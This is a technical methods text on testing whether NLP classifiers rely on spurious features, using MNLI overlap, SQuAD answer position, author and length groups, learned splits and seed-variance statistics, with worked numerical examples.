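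After subsampling, punctuation is much harder to extract from the model's representations, while overlap is as easy to extract as before. Joshi and colleagues explain that "!!" no longer helps the model once it stops predicting the label, but the model still needs overlap and negation in combination with other information. For example, a classifier can still recover the presence of "not" from a representation of "not good". They found the same contrast in synthetic tasks.

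The table supports this less uniformly than they suggest. Product of experts hardly reduces the compression of punctuation, and debiased focal loss slightly increases it. The change from 3.5 to 3.6 for overlap is too small to be meaningful, because the compression of overlap typically varied by 0.1 to 0.5 between runs in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments with BERT. They did find larger increases, from 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning to as much as 4.9 after debiasing. The figures are comparable only within a column, since punctuation at 10.2 is still far easier to extract than overlap at any of its measured values.

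### Predicting the result before training

Both experiments need a trained model, so they can't establish in advance what a group-invariance test should find. Relabelling can be done before training. But even if a feature is irrelevant, accuracy may differ between the groups because they differ in other ways. Reviews that mention "Titanic" might be longer, or contain more comparisons with other films. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding "!!" to randomly chosen examples of each label.

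These points lead to a rule that an experimenter can apply before training:

1. Describe an edit that would move an example into the other group and change nothing else of importance. If there is no such edit, don't predict equal accuracy.
2. Make the edit on random examples from both groups, adding the feature in one and removing it in the other. Have people who don't know the original labels relabel them. If no label changes in 73 examples, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 5%.
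3. Check that the groups are otherwise alike, or make them so by assigning the feature at random within each label.
4. Predict equal accuracy, label by label and within a stated margin, only if the labels survive step 2, the groups pass step 3 and the training labels are balanced. Otherwise, write down which labels should suffer and why.

Some features are irrelevant in one text and necessary in another. Race and gender, for example, matter for some requests to a language model and not for others. Demir and colleagues label each pair of prompts in advance by whether the difference between them should affect the answer, following a policy developed with domain experts, and train the model for consistency only where it should not. An experimenter could use the same labelling to predict equal accuracy only on the examples where the feature is irrelevant.

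For necessary features, an experimenter can still test a trained model with edits that happen to preserve the label. Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to remove a feature with a minimal edit and another to confirm that the relation between premise and hypothesis had not changed. They then measured how far the classifier's prediction shifted. On MNLI, BERT depended on nine of their ten candidate features and RoBERTa on six.

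A test can also keep the feature fixed and vary the label, as HANS does, but the result depends heavily on the sentences. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs in MNLI with overlap above 0.8.

The rule gives different predictions for the two features in the original experiment. Adding "!!" doesn't change the label, and the experimenters controlled which examples received it, so they could predict equal accuracy on all three labels. No simple edit takes a pair from above 0.8 overlap to below 0.2, and smaller edits often change the label. Under the rule, they would have predicted a drop in accuracy for overlap, mainly on low-overlap entailments, because those require knowledge that a model seldom learns from high-overlap pairs.

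## Dividing the data into two groups

After choosing a feature and predicting its effect, the experimenter assigns the examples to two groups. For a known feature, this takes five steps: writing the feature as a function, choosing thresholds, dropping the examples between them, balancing the labels within each group, and making the groups the same size. A careless choice at any step can create or hide a gap in accuracy.

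### Functions and thresholds

A function here is a fixed rule that turns a text into a number or a yes-or-no answer. For word overlap, Rajaee and colleagues use

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

where |h| is the number of words in the hypothesis and |h ∩ p| is the number it shares with the premise. The formula doesn't settle whether "The" and "the" are the same word, or what to do when a word occurs twice. All but one of their worked examples fit a rule in which each word of the premise can match only one word of the hypothesis. The table below applies that rule, ignores capitals and punctuation, and uses the thresholds from the original experiment (above 0.8 for the high group, below 0.2 for the low group). The sentences are theirs, apart from an invented hypothesis in the middle row.

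| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Overlap | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a blue shirt and green hat looks up at the camera. | A woman wearing a blue shirt and green hat looks at the camera. | Entailment | 12/13 = 0.92 | High |
| A couple sits in the grass. | The couple sits on a bench. | Contradiction | 4/6 = 0.67 | Dropped |
| Several young people sit at a table playing poker. | Youthful human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game. | Entailment | 1/14 = 0.07 | Low |

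The last pair shares only the word "a", which occurs once in the premise and twice in the hypothesis. Counting both occurrences would raise the overlap to 0.14. Capitalization can have a larger effect. If "The" and "the" count as different words, the middle pair shares only "couple" and "sits", and its overlap falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Different definitions of the same idea can also divide a dataset very differently. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose method writes features as small programs, produced three definitions of overlap for MNLI. The shares below are calculated from their figures for a sample in which each label is equally common.

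| Condition for "high overlap" | Share of pairs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The sentences have at least three words in common | about 76% |
| The shared words number more than half the length of the shorter sentence | about 24% |
| The shared words make up more than 40% of all distinct words in the pair | about 16% |

When the function returns a number, the experimenter also needs thresholds. A single threshold of 0.5 would separate a pair with an overlap of 0.49 from one with 0.51, although they hardly differ. Dropping the pairs in the middle gives a clearer contrast, but it leaves less data and affects what the groups contain. For example, if the high group has overlaps above 0.8 and the low group has overlaps below 0.2, a hypothesis of five words or fewer can enter the high group only with full overlap and the low group only with none, because it can't have an overlap between 0.8 and 1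 or between 0 and 0.2.

Full overlap needs particular care because models do much worse on non-entailed pairs that have it. In tests by Rajaee and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 83.0% just below full overlap and 13.3% at full overlap. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in a high-overlap group would average about 76% if a tenth of them had full overlap, and about 48% if half did. An experimenter can put full-overlap pairs in a separate group, or at least report their share. Experimenters should also set the thresholds before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the one with the largest gap would exaggerate the effect.

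### Balancing labels and sizes

A model's accuracy can differ between groups with different label proportions even if the model ignores the feature. Suppose a model gets 90% of entailments and 70% of other pairs right, regardless of their overlap. It will score 86% on a group in which 80% of pairs are entailments, and 74% on a group in which 20% are.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, state the requirement formally. They study training methods that penalise a model for behaving differently across groups. For any two labels y and y′ and any two groups g and g′, they require

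P(y | g) / P(y′ | g) = P(y | g′) / P(y′ | g′)

Under their assumptions about how the data arise, they proved that if this condition fails, a model that fully satisfies the training constraint must still depend on the spurious feature. An existing method for forming groups automatically violated the condition on MNLI, where the ratio between two labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

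Balancing can discard much of a dataset. In an invented example with 100,000 pairs, the thresholds exclude 64,000, and the other 36,000 go through two rounds of random subsampling.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, at the start | 9,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 15,000 |
| Low overlap, at the start | 3,000 | 10,500 | 7,500 | 21,000 |
| High overlap, labels balanced | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
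| Low overlap, labels balanced | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Each group, sizes matched | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 7,200 |

Neutral pairs with high overlap are the rarest combination, so they limit how many pairs the experimenter can keep from each of the others. This leaves only 14,400 of the original 100,000 pairs, and the experimenter has to hold some of those back for testing.

The condition above requires each label to make up the same proportion of both groups, but the labels do not have to be equally common, so fewer pairs need to be discarded. Taking the smaller of the two groups' starting counts for each label gives 3,000 entailments, 2,400 neutral pairs and 3,600 contradictions in each group. That is 9,000 pairs per group instead of 7,200, but a model that always answers "contradiction" now scores 40% instead of 33%.

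Chen and colleagues instead keep every example and weight it. In the invented high group, the labels would count equally if each entailment had a weight of 0.56 and each neutral pair a weight of 2.08. But the group would still contain only 2,400 different neutral pairs.

Another option is to fill the small cells with edited texts, as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) does for a dataset of biographies. It spreads the edits evenly over the two classes so that traces of editing don't predict the label. It also uses the same 582 biographies in three test sets: one in which the shortcut matches the label as often as in training, one in which the match is reversed, and one in which the two are independent. Differences between the underlying biographies therefore can't explain a difference in scores. Editing only works for features that can be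 changed without changing the label, which rules out most changes to overlap.

Related examples should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. MNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, so a random held-out sample from the high group will contain premises that the model has already seen in training. If this overlap makes the held-out pairs easier, it raises in-group accuracy and may raise cross-group accuracy less. Dividing the data by premise before forming the groups avoids the problem. Dhar and colleagues list dependencies between training and test data as a recurring concern in evaluation.

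Related examples can have a large effect on scores. In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise attributes such as "has four legs" from image models' representations of 1,854 kinds of object. With a random split, the classifiers for one model scored 43.2 points above chance on average, compared with 25.1 when whole categories, such as containers, had to be on one side. The researchers also wanted a similar share of positive examples on both sides, and they dropped 66 of the 277 attributes because they couldn't divide them acceptably.

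### Injected and natural features

Even with balanced labels and equal sizes, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the chosen feature. This depends largely on whether the experimenter adds the feature to the texts (an injected feature) or the texts already have it (a natural feature).

If the experimenter adds "!!" to randomly chosen examples of each label, the examples with and without the mark otherwise differ only by chance. The groups may still be small after the labels are balanced. Of the roughly 98,000 training pairs that Joshi and colleagues marked with "!!", only 10% were entailments or contradictions. If these were evenly divided between the two labels, balancing would leave about 14,700 marked pairs.

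Groups divided by a natural feature also differ in other properties, such as length when the feature is overlap. If a hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as its premise, at most two-thirds of its words can match under the counting rule above, so the pair can't enter the high group. In the sample that Ravuru and Srivastava used, 60% of such pairs were neutral, compared with a third of all pairs. The low group can therefore contain neutral pairs with these long hypotheses, which the high group excludes.

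The groups may also differ in genre. A long premise has more words to match, so genres with long premises will tend to have more overlap. The groups may differ in difficulty too, since Rajaee and colleagues found that even models trained on all of MNLI do worse on low-overlap entailments.

The original experiment compared an irrelevant injected feature ("!!") with a necessary natural one (overlap). Accuracy held for "!!" and fell for overlap. This could be because overlap was necessary, or because natural features differ from injected ones in other ways. Telling these explanations apart requires also testing a necessary injected feature and an irrelevant natural one.

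| | Irrelevant to the label | Necessary for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | "!!" at the end of a hypothesis | A symbol that reverses the label |
| Natural | The person who wrote the example | Word overlap |

Joshi and colleagues also built a dataset with an injected necessary feature, although they used it to study representations and not for a group-invariance test. Each example is a sequence of ten whole numbers. If the sequence doesn't contain a 2, the label is 1 when the first two numbers are identical and 0 otherwise. If 2 appears anywhere, the labels are reversed. A model that trains only on sequences without a 2, learns their rule perfectly, and ignores the 2 when it appears will get every sequence with a 2 wrong. The two groups can have the same length, the same label balance and nearly the same content, so necessity alone can cause a drop in accuracy. This supports Joshi and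 colleagues' explanation, but we can't tell from it how much of the drop for overlap comes from necessity.

### Groups defined by author or length

The identity of an example's writer is a natural feature outside the text. It is irrelevant in the sense used here, because the same sentence would have the same label if someone else had written it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether BERT could handle examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data.

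"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) uses MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). For each dataset, it selects five sets of five annotators who each wrote few examples. It holds out all the examples from one set at a time, trains BERT on the rest, and compares the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size.

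| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Change in accuracy over the five comparisons, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The drop on OpenBookQA is consistent, but its size is uncertain. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 held-out questions, and its standard deviation across runs was 7.8 points.

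Some annotators may simply write harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this on the five most productive annotators in each dataset. They held out one annotator's examples, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so those questions weren't too hard for BERT to learn. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, and they concluded that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

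These results fill the remaining cell of the table. A natural feature can be irrelevant to the label and still produce a large gap, presumably because annotators differ in their topics and phrasing. So the result for "!!" in the original experiment may have been good partly because the feature was injected.

Length is another way to define groups, and it can be irrelevant to the method a task requires. Copying a string works the same way however long the string is. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of zeros and ones. The models started from scratch and learned simple editing operations from 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output string was right. These are the accuracies, in percent, on strings that the models hadn't seen:

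| Operation | Up to 10 characters | 11 to 15 | 16 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a character at the end | 59.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove the last character | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse the string | 0.0 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

A random split of the 11-to-15 group would have suggested that the copying model had learned to copy. A follow-up, *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024), found that models often succeeded on shorter strings and that their outputs on longer ones were often partly correct. Other structural properties, such as the length of segments within a string, could matter as much as total length.

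Variš and Bojar also trained separate English-to-Czech translation models on sentences of different lengths. Each model tended to do best on sentences close in length to its training data, and one trained on translations of 71 to 80 tokens produced outputs up to ten times too long for the shortest sentences. These results grouped sentences by the length of the Czech translation. Grouping by the length of the English source gave a less clear pattern, partly because Czech lengths then overlapped between groups. The models' performance depended on output length, so a function that measured input length separated the groups less well.

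The group with the shortest sentences also had far more data, with 30.9 million sentence pairs against 0.4 million for the longest. The researchers acknowledge that the models trained on the longest sentences may have performed poorly because they had too little data.

They then made length an injected feature by joining short sentences until the Czech side had 51 to 60 tokens, and trained new models on the result. When the short sentences had 11 to 20 or 21 to 30 tokens, the new models translated long sentences about as well as a model trained on real long sentences. Joining sentences of up to 10 tokens worked less well, perhaps because the model never saw connections between distant words. Much of the original weakness on long sentences was therefore due to length itself rather than the more complex grammar that usually comes with it.

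### Matching on other properties

An experimenter who can't inject a feature can at least make the two groups alike in other measurable respects, called covariates. For overlap, these include the lengths of the premise and hypothesis, and the genre. The simplest method is to divide the examples into bands by covariate and keep the same number from each group in each band. The table below shows this for the entailments in the invented dataset.

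| Length of hypothesis | High overlap | Low overlap | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 words | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 8 to 12 words | 4,100 | 900 | 900 |
| 13 words or more | 4,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 9,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 |

The experimenter repeats this for the other two labels and balances the results. Each additional covariate multiplies the number of cells. Three length bands, five training genres and three labels make 45 cells, and the smaller group in each cell limits how many examples can be kept. A common alternative is to train a simple classifier to predict the group from the covariates, then pair examples from the two groups to which it gives similar probabilities.

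After matching, a classifier that sees only the covariates should predict which group an example came from no better than chance. Expecting the same of a classifier that sees the words is unrealistic. Søgaard and colleagues found that a simple classifier using common words could tell two sections of the same newspaper corpus apart with 64% accuracy.

The errors of a model trained on MNLI are a poor measure of difficulty for matching the groups. If that model already treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, matching on its errors will remove the pairs that would reveal the problem. Agreement among human annotators is a safer measure, though it captures only some kinds of difficulty. Matching also makes the groups less typical. In the invented example, it removes most high-overlap entailments with long hypotheses, so the result no longer describes high-overlap entailments in general.

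### Splits found by search

All of this assumes that someone already suspects a particular feature. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, use an algorithm that searches for a difficult split without being given a feature in advance. It consists of two neural networks. The Splitter assigns each example to a training set or a test set, and the Predictor learns the task from the training set.

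1. The Splitter begins with a random split.
2. A fresh Predictor trains on the training part. A third of that part is set aside to decide when to stop, which limits memorisation.
3. The Predictor labels the test part.
4. The Splitter learns to move examples that the Predictor got right out of the test part and to keep those it got wrong.
5. The process repeats from step 2 with the new split until the gap stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

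Without restrictions, the Splitter could succeed in uninteresting ways, for example by leaving almost nothing to train on or by putting all the entailments in the test part. Two penalties discourage this. Let z = 1 mean that an example goes into the training part and z = 0 that it goes into the test part. The penalties are

Ω₁ = KL( P(z) ‖ Bernoulli(δ) )

Ω₂ = KL( P(y | z = 1) ‖ P(y) ) + KL( P(y | z = 0) ‖ P(y) )

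KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Bernoulli(δ) is the distribution in which an example goes into the training part with probability δ. With δ = 0.75, as in all their experiments, Ω₁ is zero when three-quarters of the data are in the training part, and 0.14 when half are. Ω₂ penalises differences between the label proportions in each part and those in the whole dataset. If three labels were equally common and the test part contained only one of them, the test part's term in Ω₂ would be 1.10. The Splitter minimises the sum of Ω₁, Ω₂ and its error in predicting which test examples the Predictor gets right.

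On MNLI, a BERT-based Predictor scored 79.4% on the test part of a random split and 27.8% on the test part of the learned split. Guessing would give about 33%. On held-out examples from the training part of the learned split, it scored 93.6%.

The learned split reflected a known shortcut. Most pairs with negation words in the training part were contradictions, while most of those in the test part were entailments or neutral. Although the labels were balanced overall, negation still predicted "contradiction" during training and then misled the model during testing. The Splitter could produce this split because it receives the correct label as well as the text. The two parts are therefore not groups in the sense of a group-invariance test, where a feature of the text alone decides the group.

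The split was still useful for training. Bao and Barzilay used it to train a model with Group-DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, and the model's accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation was 72.1%. Ordinary training gave 60.4%, and Group-DRO with correct information about negation gave 77.7%.

A split can also be hard because of mistakes in the data. When Bao and Barzilay mislabelled 10% or 20% of the images in a set of handwritten digits, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled images in the test part. The method can't find a weakness if the dataset has no examples that expose it. Suppose a model has to tell polar bears from samoyeds, a breed of white dog. If every polar bear in the photographs stands on snow and every samoyed on grass, no split will show that the model relies on the background.

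UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, searches for features instead, so its results are rules that people can read and reuse. On MNLI, it worked as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels, drawn from a sample of 5,000, and wrote 625 candidate features as one-line programs. One of them checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.
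2. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172.
3. A statistical test looked for an association between each feature and a label in 70% of the sample, then again in the other 30%. To pass, a feature had to raise the odds of the label by a factor of at least 1.5 both times. After further filtering, the researchers kept the ten highest-scoring features.
4. GPT-4o removed each feature from real examples with the label-preserving edits described earlier. A feature counted as confirmed if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant.

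The last step confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing one of the overlap features lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8. These figures may overstate the effect of a single feature, because the edits often removed several at once. People checked 100 edits, half of them from another dataset, and found that 94 had preserved the label.

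The only feature that failed for both models had the strongest association with a label in the data. It combines a word such as "always" in the premise with a word such as "never" in the hypothesis, and raises the odds of contradiction tenfold. But the test had only 27 edited examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore the feature.

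It would also make a poor basis for groups. By their figures, it occurs in about 0.4% of pairs, or about 1,600 in the MNLI training set, and 83% of those are contradictions, so balancing the labels would leave at most about 400 pairs. Negation in the hypothesis is far more practical because it occurs in about a fifth of pairs. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that no short program can detect, such as those involving topic or style.

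### Why a hard split does not show how common a weakness is

A split like Bao and Barzilay's proves that a model can do well on one part of a dataset and fail on another. It doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, because the search selects examples on which the model fails. The size of the test part doesn't indicate the failure rate either, since the search aims for a quarter of the data however many examples are difficult.

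Suppose a model gets 28% of the difficult examples right and 90% of all others. If difficult examples make up 2% of the texts the model is used on, its overall accuracy will be about 89%, and if they make up 25%, about 75%. Its accuracy on the hard split is 28% in both cases.

Experiments confirm that hard splits do not reliably predict performance on new data. Søgaard and colleagues used a mathematical measure of distance between texts to make the training and test parts as different as they could. This split overestimated performance on new text from similar sources on four of their seven tasks and underestimated it on the other three, though on average its estimate was closer than a random split's. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), a study of dividing words into their meaningful parts, found that random splits gave more reliable estimates when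 the new test words were also a random sample.

Finding out how common a weakness is requires counting the relevant examples in a random sample of the texts the model will process. This is easy with a feature from UNMASK, because its program runs on any text. The Splitter needs the correct label of each example, so it can't sort a new sample until people have labelled it.

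## Training, control runs and statistics

Besides the two models that train on one group each, a complete test includes a third, the size-matched control, which trains on a random sample of the whole dataset that is as large as one training group. These accuracies, in percent, are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on a | Tested on b |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 92 | 74 |
| Group b | 85 | 80 |
| Random sample of both (control) | 90 | 79 |

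All three models start from the same pretrained model and train with the same settings.

The control run uses the same amount of training data, but drawn from both groups. Without it, the effect of having less data can be mistaken for a difference between groups. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict which AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face become popular, and tested them across domains. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random popular model above a random unpopular one. Classifiers predicting the popularity of language models, measured by downloads, had an AUROC of 0.861 when trained on other language models, but averaged 0.664 when trained on a single other domain. The language domain had 27,809 entries and the others had between 1,913 and 20,276, so part of the drop could come from having less training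 data. Pooling the other four domains gave 32,229 entries but an AUROC of only 0.713, so the amount of data can't explain the whole drop.

### The target-referenced gap

In the invented table, the model trained on a has a raw gap of 92 − 74 = 18 points. But group b seems to be harder, since even the model trained on it reaches only 80%. The target-referenced gap takes this into account by comparing two models on the same group:

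target-referenced gap = A(t→t) − A(s→t)

For the model trained on a, this is 80 − 74 = 6 points. The other 12 points of the raw gap are the difference between the two in-group accuracies:

A(s→s) − A(s→t) = [A(t→t) − A(s→t)] + [A(s→s) − A(t→t)]

18 = 6 + 12

The raw gap therefore mixes a failure to transfer with a difference in difficulty. In the other direction, the target-referenced gap is 92 − 85 = 7, but the raw gap is 80 − 85 = −5, which wrongly suggests that there was no failure to transfer. Averaging over both directions cancels the difference in difficulty, and both measures give 6.5.

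Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the two measures the source drop and the target drop. They illustrate the four possible combinations of signs with these hypothetical scores:

| A(s→s) | A(s→t) | A(t→t) | Raw gap | Target-referenced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
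| 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The raw gap in the second row looks like a serious weakness, but the model beats one trained on the target group. In the third row, the model does worse than one trained on the target group, which can't be seen from the raw gap alone.

They then measured both gaps in more than 14,000 shifts between domains, across seven tasks and 21 models. For fine-tuned models on five genres of MNLI, differences in difficulty accounted for an average of 83% of the variation in the raw gap, but only 6% of the variation in the target-referenced gap. In sentiment analysis the figures were 34% and 8%, so the raw gap is less misleading there. Test sets like HANS have no training split, which is one reason researchers often report only the raw gap. A group-invariance test has training data for both groups, so researchers can report both gaps.

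The target-referenced gap also has a weakness, because a model trained on b may score well on b by using patterns that exist only in b. The control provides a second reference and scores 79% on b, 5 points above the model trained on a.

### Answer position in SQuAD

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of what these controls can do. It used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. BERT answers by predicting the positions of the answer's first and last words. The score is F1, which measures how well the words of the predicted answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

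In 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions, the answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on these alone and tested it on questions of both kinds. They also ran several controls:

| BERT's training data | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Random sample of the same size | | | 85.06 |
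| All training questions | 88.68 | 88.61 | 88.63 |
| First-sentence answers, rest of passage removed | | | 81.18 |
| First-sentence answers, sentences shuffled | | | 81.90 |

The test set has 3,637 questions of the first kind and 6,933 of the second, so we can check the overall score in the first row:

(3,637 × 85.81 + 6,933 × 12.12) / 10,570 = 37.48

BERT scores 3.57 points lower when trained on the random sample than when trained on everything, because it has less data. Training on questions with first-sentence answers instead of a random sample lowers the score by another 47.58 points. Difficulty explains almost none of this second drop, because BERT trained on all questions does equally well on questions with first-sentence answers and on the rest. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all the remaining questions, so we can't calculate the exact target-referenced gap, but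 88.61 − 12.12 ≈ 76 points is a reasonable approximation.

The last two rows help to explain the failure. In the truncation run, Ko and colleagues kept the same first-sentence questions but cut each training passage after its first sentence. BERT then had no practice with later sentences, yet it scored 81.18 on complete passages. The failure came from training on full passages in which the later sentences never contained the answer. Neither the narrowness of the questions nor the lack of practice at finding answers late in a passage was the main cause, because the truncation run had both limitations.

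Truncation also shortens the training passages, so it cannot rule out that long passages are a problem in themselves. The shuffling run kept every sentence but changed the order, so that answers could appear anywhere. Its score of 81.90 rules out passage length as the problem. It also shows that BERT had not mainly learned to recognise the style of opening sentences, since a model could still have used that style after shuffling. Both runs scored 3 to 4 points below the random sample, perhaps because truncation and shuffling damage the context.

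In the overlap experiment, the labels were balanced, so high overlap did not reveal the label. In SQuAD, however, position is part of the answer, so a model can learn this shortcut within the training group, where looking only in the first sentence eliminates most wrong answers. Balancing the labels can't prevent this, because the two groups have no correct answers in common.

Ko and colleagues also found that BERT could do much better with the original training questions. During training, they combined its prediction with a fixed guess that the answer was in the first sentence, so BERT had less to gain from learning that rule itself. They removed the guess for testing. When the weight on the guess was learned, BERT's score on answers in later sentences rose from 12.12 to 79.79, and it scored 85.15 on first-sentence answers.

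They trained in both directions on two other datasets, with equal numbers of questions in each group. On news articles, BERT scored 27.99 overall after training on first-sentence answers and 56.15 after training on the others. On questions from Google searches, it scored 56.79 after training on first-sentence answers and 49.59 after training on the others. Results in one direction therefore don't reliably predict results in the other.

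### Deciding when to stop training

Developers usually check a model's accuracy on a validation set during training and keep the version, or checkpoint, that does best. In a group-invariance test, the validation examples must come only from the group that the model trains on. If the experimenter trains a model on group a but picks the checkpoint that does best on group b, the choice uses information about b and the measured cross-group accuracy is too high. Each group therefore needs separate training, validation and test sets, and the control needs a mixed validation set.

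Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how the data used to select checkpoints affects test accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT for NLI and selected checkpoints either on ordinary MNLI examples or on 80% of a specialised test set, keeping the other 20% for the final test. Selecting on the specialised set raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS, and from 41.1% to 48.2% on a set of numerical problems. These gains are larger than some of the gaps that a group-invariance test has to detect.

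Stopping on in-group data may end training while cross-group accuracy is still rising, as accuracy on HANS was in the longer training runs by Tu and colleagues. A sensible compromise is to fix the stopping rule in advance, use it for the main result, and publish the cross-group accuracy of every checkpoint.

### Random seeds and individual labels

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. A random seed determines the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the training examples, and both affect what the model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only these two things. The table shows accuracy in percent:

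| Test examples | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 1 |
| HANS overlap pairs, entailed | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS overlap pairs, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who saw only the best run might conclude that BERT has some ability to distinguish who did what to whom, while one who saw only the worst run would conclude the opposite. Neither could have detected the problem from the ordinary MNLI score. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±30 points with three runs, ±9 with ten, and ±2 with a hundred.

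Reporting by label matters here too, because the 62% mean over both kinds of overlap pair would hide the failure on one kind. Low variation between seeds can also mean that a model fails every time, as it does on passives.

Zhou and colleagues trained several models with ten seeds each and found the same contrast between stable standard tests and unstable specialised ones. Adjusted for the size of the test set, the standard deviation was up to 27 times that on ordinary MNLI pairs. To find out why, they split the variance of accuracy into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a model gets example i right and 0 otherwise, then for N examples

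Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part of the variance comes from examples that change independently, and the second from examples that change together. For BERT, the first part made up more than half of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS, where examples from the same template tend to switch between right and wrong together. Generating more HANS examples therefore hardly improves the estimate, but training more models does. Natural text is usually more varied, but low-overlap entailments could still switch together if they all depend on how strongly a model associates low overlap with non-entailment.

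The random seed still affects results for recent models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a large language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method they were trying to interpret. The usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, doesn't include this variation. In another comparison, changing the seed cut accuracy on one of three labels from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two.

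They estimate the number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ as

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, for a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detection. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting the invented target-referenced gap of 6 points would take 12 runs per training group. That is only a rough guide, because three runs say little about the true σ. For scale, Joshi and colleagues needed up to 12 hours per run, so 12 runs for each of the three training sets could take 18 days on one graphics card.

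Pretraining adds variation that changing only the fine-tuning seed doesn't capture. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) compared 278 small models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The highest cross-group accuracy each model reached during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%.

### Paired comparisons and confidence intervals

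Besides adjusting for difficulty, the target-referenced gap has a statistical advantage. It compares two models on the same test examples, so the experimenter can look at each example in turn. Suppose group b has 2,000 test examples and the two models in the invented table do as follows:

| | a-trained model right | a-trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| b-trained model right | 1,400 | 200 |
| b-trained model wrong | 80 | 320 |

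The b-trained model gets 1,600 right (80%) and the a-trained model gets 1,480 right (74%). For each example, let d be 1 if only the b-trained model is right, −1 if only the a-trained model is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of d is the gap of 6 points, and its standard error is

SE = √(Var(d) / n) = √(0.1364 / 2,000) = 0.0083

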